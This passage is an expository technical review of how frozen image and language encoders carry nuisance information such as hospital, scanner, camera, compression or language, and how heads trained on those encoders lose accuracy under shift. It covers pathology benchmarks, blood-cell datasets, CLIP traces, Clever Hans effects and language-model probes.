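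Compression alone fails when the core features contain only part of the label information. In one example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label records whether two binary core features differ, with some labels flipped at random, and a binary nuisance copies the label more reliably than the core features predict it. The core features take 2 bits and the nuisance at most 1, so compression favours the nuisance. Invariance training removes it if its reliability varies between populations. When a dataset contains both kinds of nuisance, each method removes the one that the other misses, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both if nobody knows which case applies.

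The experiments support the recommendation only in part. In practice, the method penalises the variance of the classifier's output, which limits the output's entropy. The table gives error rates on two artificial tasks with six training populations.

| Training method | Core features contain all label information | Core features contain part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| With entropy penalty | 0.02 | 0.26 |
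| With invariance | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| With both | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Each method helped where the theory predicts, but the combination did badly on the first task. With three training populations, the combination had solved the first task perfectly, but every method had been close to guessing on the second. Ahuja and colleagues think better tuning would help the combination. A laboratory with labelled slides from only one hospital cannot use invariance training, because it has no second population to compare.

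## Do frozen medical image encoders make errors that follow the hospital or scanner?

Microscope images of tissue are a good place to test the theory because frozen encoders are standard there and archives usually record which hospital a slide came from. Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans its slides a little differently, which visibly changes the colour and sharpness of the image. These differences are a nuisance in the theory's sense because they have nothing to do with disease. Sorting white blood cells into types from photographs of blood smears raises the same problem, with other microscopes and stains.

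Three findings are needed to conclude that leftover information causes errors at a new hospital. The encoder's vector must encode the hospital, which a probe can show. The head's predictions must depend on that information. And that dependence must explain the loss of accuracy, since the patients, tissue mix and labelling may also differ at a new hospital. Most studies establish only one or two of these.

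### Counting neighbours

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index that doesn't require training a probe. ("Foundation model" is the usual name for a large pretrained encoder in this field.) Software cuts each slide into small squares called patches, and the encoder turns every patch into a vector. For each patch, one finds the k patches with the most similar vectors, then counts how many belong to the same class, such as the same cancer type, and how many come from the same hospital. The index adds up both counts over all patches and divides:

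R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

Suppose k is 5 and a tumour patch from hospital 1 has these neighbours:

| Neighbour | Tissue | Hospital | Same class? | Same hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumour | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | healthy | 1 | no | yes |
| 3 | tumour | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | healthy | 1 | no | yes |
| 5 | tumour | 0 | yes | no |

Three neighbours share the patch's class and four share its hospital, so this patch alone would give R = 3/4 = 0.75. A value above 1 means that class affects which patches lie close together more than hospital does, provided there are about as many classes as hospitals. With two classes and ten hospitals, random vectors would give an R of about 5.

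Neighbours 1 and 3 share both properties. They appear in both counts, so they pull R towards 1 without showing which property brought them close. The current version of the index leaves them out. It compares SO, the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, with OS, the number with another class from the same hospital:

index = SO / (SO + OS).

In the example, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the index is 0.33. For the same neighbours, R is above 1 exactly when this index is above 0.5. Apart from this threshold, the two scales are not comparable. Scores also depend on k, which de Jong and colleagues set to 50 and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) sets to 25.

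Both versions describe how prominently the vectors encode the hospital. Like probe accuracy, they do not establish that a head's predictions depend on it.

### Mistakes that come from the same hospital

De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 had an R above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A logistic regression on the vectors identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, the regression identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83% accuracy.

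They then examined the errors of their main head, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a patch to the most common class among its closest training patches. They used only breast and colon cancer, the two types with images from all five centres. For each misclassified patch, they checked which centres the neighbours from the wrongly predicted class came from. These neighbours were typically images of the other cancer from the patch's own centre. If the centre had no effect on the encoding, one in five would come from that centre. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours.

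This is good evidence that a nearest-neighbour head uses information about the hospital. But such a head has no weights, so it can't learn to ignore that information. To see whether logistic regression has the same problem, de Jong and colleagues checked the patches that the nearest-neighbour head most often got wrong for centre-related reasons, and found that logistic regression also got these wrong more often. That evidence is weaker, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for any head. The experiment also did not measure a loss of accuracy at a new hospital, because the training and test images came from the same five centres.

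### PathoROB

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues turned this approach into a public benchmark called PathoROB. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. PathoROB's four datasets contain about 100,000 patches, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Two datasets come from TCGA, one contains lymph nodes from breast cancer patients (Camelyon), and one contains oesophageal tissue. Kömen and colleagues balanced the classes and centres so that the centre does not predict the class.

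They tested 20 encoders and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, the centre could be predicted from the vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that index scores in the 2025 version ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of pretraining data. Encoders trained on images paired with text also did well. More pretraining data usually comes with a larger network and more hospitals, so the correlation doesn't show which of these helps.

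*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for each source of images. The table shows its results for seven encoders before fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Average | Lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.703 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
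| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 |

Midnight-12k learned from 12,000 slides and UNI2-h from more than 350,000, yet their average scores are almost identical, so the amount of training data is not decisive. The same encoder can score well on one tissue and badly on another. On lymph nodes, 98% of the neighbours counted in Phikon-v2's score were images of the wrong class from the same hospital.

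The scanner probably explains much of this. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph node images from five Dutch centres. The vectors from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed one cloud, while those from the two centres with other scanners each formed a separate cloud. When an algorithm grouped the vectors without using labels, its groups matched the centres fairly well (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but matched the presence of cancer no better than chance (0.00).

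### Training on hospitals that predict the class

To test whether heads use this information, Kömen and colleagues trained linear heads on sets of images in which class and centre were increasingly correlated. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) repeated the experiment and describe its design in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. The totals for each class and each centre stay fixed across training sets, and only the number of images in each combination of class and centre changes. Cramér's V measures the strength of the correlation, from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). For two yes-or-no properties, V is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so the 90% population in the tissue example has a V of 0.8. The test images are balanced and come either from the training centres or from new ones.

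With this design, a drop in performance on balanced images from the training centres can only come from the changed combinations. The experiment therefore shows that the head's use of the centre explains the drop. Grisi and colleagues found that performance dropped less for encoders with a higher robustness index, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 across 20 encoders, depending on the dataset.

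Grisi and colleagues express losses as a share of the accuracy above chance, because the same proportional fall in raw accuracy can be a small or a total loss by that measure. In a two-class task, falls from 60% to 50% and from 95% to 79% are both about a sixth of the starting accuracy, but the first removes all of the accuracy above chance and the second removes about a third of it. Grisi and colleagues applied this measure to four encoders that turn a whole slide into a single vector, with heads trained on 400 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Averaged over the whole range of V, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

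When V is below 1, every class occurs at every centre, but these heads were penalised logistic regressions trained on limited samples, so their predictions could still depend on the centre.

The link between an encoder's robustness and its losses was weaker on images from new centres. Grisi and colleagues expected this, because a new centre differs in ways unrelated to the correlation they had built into the training data. An artificial correlation also doesn't show how strong such correlations are in practice, where they can be extreme. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each source-site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code predicts the cancer type perfectly. An institution may have several codes, so de Jong and colleagues could find centres with more than one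 cancer type.

In one example from PathoROB, a classification head that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue confidently classified a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

Kömen and colleagues also tried two corrections that leave the encoder unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours each image to match a reference before it enters the encoder. Batch correction adjusts the encoder's output vectors to reduce differences between centres. The corrections reduced the errors considerably, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even the two together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. One likely reason is that recolouring does not correct for differences in optics, resolution or image compression. Fine-tuning the encoder can raise the index much further, as a later section describes.

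### What an average index hides

The robustness index combines all patches into one number, but many patches contribute nothing to it. On lymph nodes, Grisi and colleagues used k = 11, which they chose with PathoROB's procedure. For most patches, each of the 11 neighbours shared both the patch's class and its centre, or neither, so none of them counted. Only 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores may be based on different patches. The first neighbour that counted was typically the 149th closest.

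Grisi and colleagues therefore measure distances instead. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same class from other centres, at an average distance d_SO, and the five nearest with another class from the same centre, at an average distance d_OS. The patch's margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

For example, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means the patch lies closer to its own class than to its own hospital, and a negative margin means the reverse. Since every patch has a margin, one can look at the whole distribution.

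| Encoder, on lymph nodes | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less | Average margin of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| Phikon-v2 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median margin, but CONCH has nearly twice as many patches where the hospital dominates. Midnight-12k has a better median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse tail. For all 20 encoders on all three datasets, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin. A laboratory that chose an encoder by its average margin could therefore miss a tissue type or a group of patients for which the encoder groups images mainly by hospital. Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that the margin can identify such groups within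 a single encoder. The margin, like a probe, covers only recorded nuisances.

The margin has little to do with how well an encoder captures disease. A nearest-neighbour probe told tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, although their median margins were at opposite ends of the range. The accuracy with which a probe could identify the centre predicted the margin much better, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Training on pathology images doesn't necessarily improve the margin. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs, had a better median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

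Tasks with finer labels may be more vulnerable. Among the four whole-slide encoders, only PRISM had a positive median margin when the label was cancer or no cancer. When Grisi and colleagues used six grades of cancer instead, all four medians were negative. But the two tests used different sets of biopsies, so the finer labels may not be the only cause.

Encoders that retain more information about a slide's origin are not always less accurate on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on patches from nine prostate biopsies. A probe identified which biopsy a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. They then trained heads to grade the tissue on eight biopsies and tested them on the ninth. The probe was most accurate with HistoEncoder (90.3%), which also had the highest grading accuracy on new biopsies (59.7%). With Virchow2, the probe was less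 accurate (81.0%), but so was grading (47.2%). Nine biopsies from one hospital are a small sample, and biopsies differ partly because of the patients' own biology, which may be useful for grading. HistoEncoder had also been trained specifically on prostate tissue.

### New hospitals, and the same slides on new scanners

Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, measured how much accuracy ten frozen encoders lose at a new hospital or on a new scanner. They left one hospital or one scanner out of the head's training data at a time and compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes hospitals and scanners across the training and test data.

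Telling bowel slides with tumours from benign ones was an easy task. In ordinary cross-validation, the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the head ranks a random tumour slide above a random benign one) was at least 0.99 for every encoder. It never fell by more than one percentage point.

On the harder task, sorting patches of breast tissue into four classes, the F1 score fell by 7 to 14 points at a new hospital and by 14 to 20 points on a new scanner. F1 combines how many cases of a class the head finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The losses were concentrated among the classes that look most alike. With Phikon-v2, the head mistook 4% of non-invasive tumour patches for invasive ones in ordinary cross-validation, 24% at new hospitals and 30% on new scanners. With Virchow2, the figures were 3%, 8% and 14%. Whether a tumour is invasive affects treatment, so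 these errors matter more than the average score suggests.

The comparison between hospitals and scanners is less certain. Images from one of the seven scanners contained no invasive tumour patches. If the study scored that class as zero for that scanner, the average F1 score would fall without any change in the encoder's behaviour. The study also measures only the total drop in performance. Leaving out a hospital removes its patients and its mix of tissue along with its stain, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the stain.

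Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, came closer to isolating the cause. They took slides of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and similar conditions, all stained at one London hospital, and scanned each slide on three scanners. They trained a separate head on each scanner's images and tested all the heads on the same test images from one of the scanners. The training slides were the same apart from one missing scan, so a difference in accuracy must come from the scanner.

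With CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM, accuracy dropped noticeably when the training images came from a different scanner than the test images, which is direct evidence that a change of scanner can reduce accuracy. With UNI-v2 and TITAN, accuracy stayed high whichever scanner supplied the training images. Yet when Chai and colleagues plotted UNI-v2's vectors, the patches of each tumour type split into three groups, one for each scanner. UNI-v2 therefore clearly encodes the scanner, even though heads trained on its vectors lost little accuracy. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also reports that predictions of lung-cancer mutations from the same tissue varied with the scanner.

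To test the effect of staining, Chai and colleagues sent thin sections from a single block of tissue for each tumour type to 30 hospital laboratories. The vectors of UNI-v2 and TITAN showed no visible grouping by laboratory. But heads trained only on the London hospital's slides did worse on 813 slides processed mostly by other laboratories. Averaged over the 14 diagnoses, accuracy fell from 94% to 84% with UNI-v2 and from 91% to 74% with CONCH-v1.5. The accuracy of a conventional network without pathology pretraining fell from 82% to 47%. The 813 slides also came from different patients, so staining may explain only part of the loss.

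Adding 121 of the outside slides to the 835 training slides significantly improved accuracy with UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5, but not with Virchow, TITAN or PRISM. The encoders stayed frozen, so at least part of the problem was that the first heads had not learned to use information already in the encoders' vectors.

### Blood cells under a different microscope

The largest losses are on images of blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen encoders, some trained on blood cells, some on tissue and some on everyday images. They trained linear heads to recognise five types of white blood cell on one dataset, Acevedo, then tested them on three datasets from other laboratories and microscopes. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five types, which weights rare and common types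 equally.

On new images from Acevedo, every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets, Sharma and Tapadiva report losses of 34% to 72%, though their individual scores imply a range of 29% to 75%. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Trained on | Acevedo | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
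| RedDino | blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | everyday images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Phikon | tissue | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |

DinoBloom-L was the best of the 15 encoders on Acevedo and tenth on MLL23. Across all 12 ways of choosing one dataset for training and another for testing, the encoder that did best on the training dataset was no longer first on the testing dataset in 8. The median correlation between the encoders' rankings on the two datasets was 0.45. These changes are unsurprising when the scores on the training dataset are so close together, but they mean a laboratory can't choose an encoder by how accurate it is on the laboratory's own images. Sharma and Tapadiva gave every encoder images 224 pixels wide, but DinoBloom-L was designed for 518 pixels, and at that size it moved up to the middle of the ranking.

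DinoBloom's results are also hard to interpret because its pretraining data included all three test datasets, though not Acevedo, the dataset used to train the heads. Sharma and Tapadiva worked out that one of the three, MLL23, is the collection that DinoBloom's developers had described only as coming from an anonymous laboratory. Pretraining on MLL23 should have helped, yet DinoBloom still did badly on it. Without a test dataset that was absent from pretraining, the study can't separate the effect of this earlier exposure from that of the new microscope.

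The heads also became overconfident. Their calibration error, the average gap between how confident a head is and how often it is right, rose from 0.004 on Acevedo to 0.35 on the other datasets. With a gap that large, a head that is 90% confident might be right only 55% of the time. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the confidence of all predictions by a single factor. A factor chosen on Acevedo reduced the error only to 0.32, while one chosen with labels from the new dataset reduced it to 0.07. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a similar finding for tissue slides, where changing the scanner worsened calibration even though the head still ranked the cases about as well as before.

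These failures differ from the ones in PathoROB's correlation experiment. Acevedo's images all come from one type of microscope, so the heads could not have learned to associate a microscope with a cell type. Instead, the new images produced vectors in regions the heads had not seen in training. Sharma and Tapadiva found the clearest change in the average value of each component. Artificially changing the stain colours did not reproduce the failure.

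A natural correction is to standardise each component with the new dataset's own mean and spread, which requires no labels. This can go wrong when one cell type dominates. Suppose a component is +1 for neutrophils and −1 for lymphocytes, the head's threshold is 0, and a new microscope adds 0.5 to everything, giving 1.5 and −0.5. If 90% of the cells are neutrophils, the mean is 1.3, and subtracting it gives 0.2 and −1.8. The neutrophils are then so close to the threshold that a little noise would push many of them below it.

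Sharma and Tapadiva's class-balanced re-standardisation avoids this by using the head's predictions. It calculates the mean for each predicted cell type and averages these means with equal weight. In the example, this gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and subtracting it restores the original +1 and −1. The method also balances the spread. It depends on the head's initial predictions being reasonably good.

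They tested both corrections on the three datasets with six different mixes of cell types. Ordinary standardisation reduced macro-F1 by 0.07 on a mix typical of patients' blood. The balanced version raised the average score in all 18 cases, by 0.059 overall, but lowered the score in 29 of the 270 combinations of encoder and case. Since this version changes only the means and spreads of the vectors, the improvement is evidence that the shift in the vectors causes part of the loss. But the average loss was about 0.5, and the same correction would have gained only about 0.1 even if it had used the true cell types instead of the head's guesses. Most of the loss has other causes, which could include more complicated effects of the microscope, differences in how the laboratories prepared the cells, or disagreements about how to label them.

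## Do general image and language encoders fail in the same way?

An everyday photograph, like a tissue slide, carries traces of how it was made. The lens and sensor leave marks, and software then sharpens, resizes and compresses the image, often with no visible effect. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues looked for these traces in 47 frozen encoders. Some were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, some were trained without labels (DINO and its relatives), and some were trained to match images with text (CLIP and its relatives).

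### Which traces an encoder keeps

To study processing, Ramos and colleagues gave each photograph a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six kinds of JPEG compression, and trained a linear probe to identify the setting from the encoder's vector. Cameras are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. The researchers collected 356,459 Flickr images with camera records, never put the same photographer in both training and test data, and masked the central 90% of every image. After masking, no encoder could recognise the subject much better than chance.

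| Trace | Possible values | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy with CLIP-style encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 17% | above 80% for the best |
| Sharpening | 3 | 33% | above 80% for the best |
| Resizing | 3 | 33% | above 80% for the best |
| Interpolation method used in resizing | 4 | 25% | well above guessing for the best |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% | above 70% for most |

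Supervised ConvNeXt encoders also kept many of these traces. Self-supervised encoders such as DINO generally kept the least information about processing. They and most other supervised encoders also contained less information about the camera. SigLIP was also trained on images and text but, unlike the other CLIP-style encoders, contained little information about the camera.

The traces also affect which images lie close together. With one large CLIP model, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2.

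### When compression follows the class

Ramos and colleagues then used a nearest-neighbour head to predict what each photograph showed, and varied which training images had which compression and other processing settings. Accuracy was only slightly lower when every training image had a different setting from the test image than when all the settings matched. Accuracy changed much more when the setting depended on the class, rising when only training images of the correct class shared the test image's setting and falling when only images of the wrong classes did. JPEG compression had the largest effect and interpolation had hardly any.

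To see why, suppose two images have a similarity of 0.5, plus 0.2 if they show the same class and 0.25 if they share a compression setting. If all the training images differ from the test image in compression, images of the correct class score 0.7 and the others 0.5, so the prediction is right. If only the images of the wrong classes share its compression setting, they score 0.75 and the correct class still scores 0.7, so the prediction is wrong.

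For one query to a CLIP-style encoder, four of the ten nearest images were of the correct class when all settings matched, eight when compression favoured the correct class, and two when it favoured the others. These arrangements are extreme because Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set around each test image. As with the pathology patches, a linear head might have learned to ignore the nuisance.

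Their retrieval test is closer to ordinary use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice under the same conditions, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to match a query photograph to its partner among photographs of other things. Every encoder did worse when those other photographs came from the same kind of camera as the query. For some, the share of correct first results fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. Because the two photographs in a pair show the same thing, this comparison isolates the effect of the camera much better than a comparison between two hospitals does.

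The same traces may help predict another label. Ramos and colleagues suspect that these traces partly explain why frozen CLIP models are good at detecting synthetic images.

### Right for the wrong reasons

These tests require someone to name the nuisance in advance. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, looked for nuisances nobody had named. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people asking the questions, and the term now covers predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. The preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), describes the method, BiLRP, which explains why an encoder gives two images similar vectors. It measures similarity as

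s = Σ z_k z′_k,

where z_k and z′_k are the k-th components of the two vectors. An existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces each component back through the network to regions of the image. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the results. For example, suppose a component is 2 for the first image, with 1.5 coming from a printed mark, and 3 for the second, with 2 coming from a similar mark. The pair of marks then accounts for 1.5 × 2 = 3 of the 6 units that this component adds to the similarity.

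Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a linear head to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The head's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-free images from a mixed collection on GitHub and none of the 45 test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between COVID images to text printed on the X-rays.

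The other two cases used ImageNet photographs of trucks and fish. CLIP gave pictures of garbage trucks similar representations partly because of a text logo in the corner. For some fish, all three unsupervised encoders responded to the person holding the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then tested linear heads on truck images with the logo added to each, and on fish images with and without people. They reweighted the species in the images with people so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish.

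| Encoder | Trucks (%) | Trucks, logo on all (%) | Fish (%) | Fish with people (%) | Fish without people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP lost much accuracy on the altered images, and 55% of its errors on them were trucks it mistook for garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Removing a few early-layer feature maps that responded strongly to text raised CLIP's accuracy on those images to 85.0%.

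The fish result is weaker than the comparison with the original accuracy suggests, because every encoder also did worse on fish without people. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without them. The pattern of errors is better evidence. More than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors on images with people were for one of the six fish that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55% for the supervised encoder.

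### The learning method or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues call biases in the learning method "a primary source" of these effects, and in the preprint they add that the data matter less. They suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins give extra weight to people because both methods match random crops of the same image, and a person in the middle of the image appears in most crops. CLIP matches images with captions, and printed text or a face often helps to identify the right caption.

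The comparisons between encoders do not settle this. CLIP and SimCLR were trained on different images as well as by different methods, so CLIP's response to logos could come from the large amount of text in web images. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised encoder are easier to compare because all three were trained on ImageNet with the same architecture. But the supervised encoder was trained with labels for these same species, so its attention to the fish is unsurprising.

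In a more direct test of the training method, reported in the appendix to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP-style encoders on the same images with and without the strong colour changes and blurring that DINOv2 uses. The augmentations greatly reduced both the processing traces and their effect on predictions, though the camera traces fell less consistently. Since the images were the same, the difference must come from the training method. However, SigLIP keeps less information about compression than other CLIP-style encoders, even though its training did not use heavy augmentation.

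The merged dataset also contributed to the failure in the X-ray example. Every COVID image came from the GitHub collection, while 94% of the other training images came from the NIH. PubMedCLIP made printed text prominent, but the head could use it only because the merged dataset tied the text to the label. The learning method strongly affects which nuisances are prominent in the vector, and the labelled data affect whether a head relies on them. The evidence therefore supports calling the learning method a primary source, but not ranking it above the data.

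### A language model as a frozen encoder

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. To build a probe, researchers run the model on a text, take the hidden state of the last token at one layer (or an average over several tokens), and fit a logistic regression that predicts a label from it. The label might be whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is correct. The text is X, the hidden state is Z, and the probe is the head. The model's weights stay frozen.

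A hidden state is far from minimal for any such label. The language model Llama-3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. It was trained mainly to predict the next token, and information about language, topic, style and punctuation helps with that task.

A probe can easily pick up one of these instead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. A logistic regression on the last token responded most strongly to punctuation.

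### Sparse features under covariate shift

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert a hidden state into a much longer vector in which nearly all entries are zero, and to rebuild the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept. If so, a probe could use the latents for the core feature and leave out those for style or punctuation.

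Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained one probe on the ordinary hidden states and another on selected latents, then compared them on eight datasets with covariate shift, using 300 shifted examples for each. Two datasets were harsher versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. For three others, they changed the language of the text, and for the last three they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The probes trained on latents often did worse than logistic regression on the hidden states.

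One possible reason was that the sparse probes had selected spurious latents. For three tasks, the researchers had another language model rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. Both gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

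In one task, the label was whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". One latent detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations, where it did not respond at all to the French phrase.

In the notation of the tissue example, let C be 1 if the text mentions a living room and A be 1 if the text is in English. The latent is close to C × A. This product equals C on English text, so the latent looks like a perfect core feature there, but on French text it is always zero and carries no information about C. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct hidden states accurately with few active latents, not to find features that stay the same across languages. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and still combine the core feature with a nuisance. A probe restricted to such latents also loses any language-neutral information in the original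 hidden state.

This is evidence against current sparse autoencoders, not every sparse method. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that sparse features of image encoders generalised better to shifted data than the original vectors did. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed the training objective and raised a score for spurious-cue removal by 7.5 points at one level of sparsity and 11.8 at another.

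*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested several methods on new combinations of known concepts. In a small artificial example, the training data paired concepts 1 and 2, and concepts 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders failed on the missing pair even with full supervision, and linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. Solving for the sparse code separately for each input recovered all the concepts. It is unclear how much of that advantage carries over to real language models, where nobody knows the true concepts.

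### One kind of shift at a time

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the topic, the writing style and how the questions were written may all have changed at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these changes. Their probes classified answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, using the hidden states of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

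To change only the style, the researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every question–answer pair in four styles (textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing), which gave 4,000 texts. The researchers trained the probe on 400 questions in textbook style and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles. To change only the specialty, they kept the textbook style, trained on 7 of 15 specialties and tested on the other 8. To change the corpus, they applied the MedQA probe to MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to the medical questions in MMLU, a general benchmark.

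| Model | AUROC on MedQA | Loss: style | Loss: specialty | Loss: MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.126 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | 0.104 | 0.045 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.21 |

The average loss on MMLU was 0.12. On MedMCQA, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, little better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA without changing the answers, and the AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561). Format therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the measured effects of style and specialty are too small to explain it even combined. By elimination, the researchers point to how the exam questions were written, most plausibly the wrong answers, but they did not test this directly. Part of the loss could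 also come from harder questions, since a probe cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks.

The ranking of the shifts is less certain than the averages suggest. For each style, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on that style's test data, but for a new corpus they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. With other ways of choosing the layer, the loss from style ranges from 0.08 to 0.16, which is always below the loss on MedMCQA but can exceed the loss on MMLU.

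Some of the loss from style came from the head, since a probe trained on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three non-textbook styles from the same hidden states. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average vectors for correct and wrong answers as its weights, did 0.07 better than logistic regression on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues attribute this gap to the ridge penalty in the logistic regression. That explanation is doubtful because, when the classes are balanced, a heavier penalty turns the regression's weights towards that same difference of averages.

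### Probes that failed elsewhere

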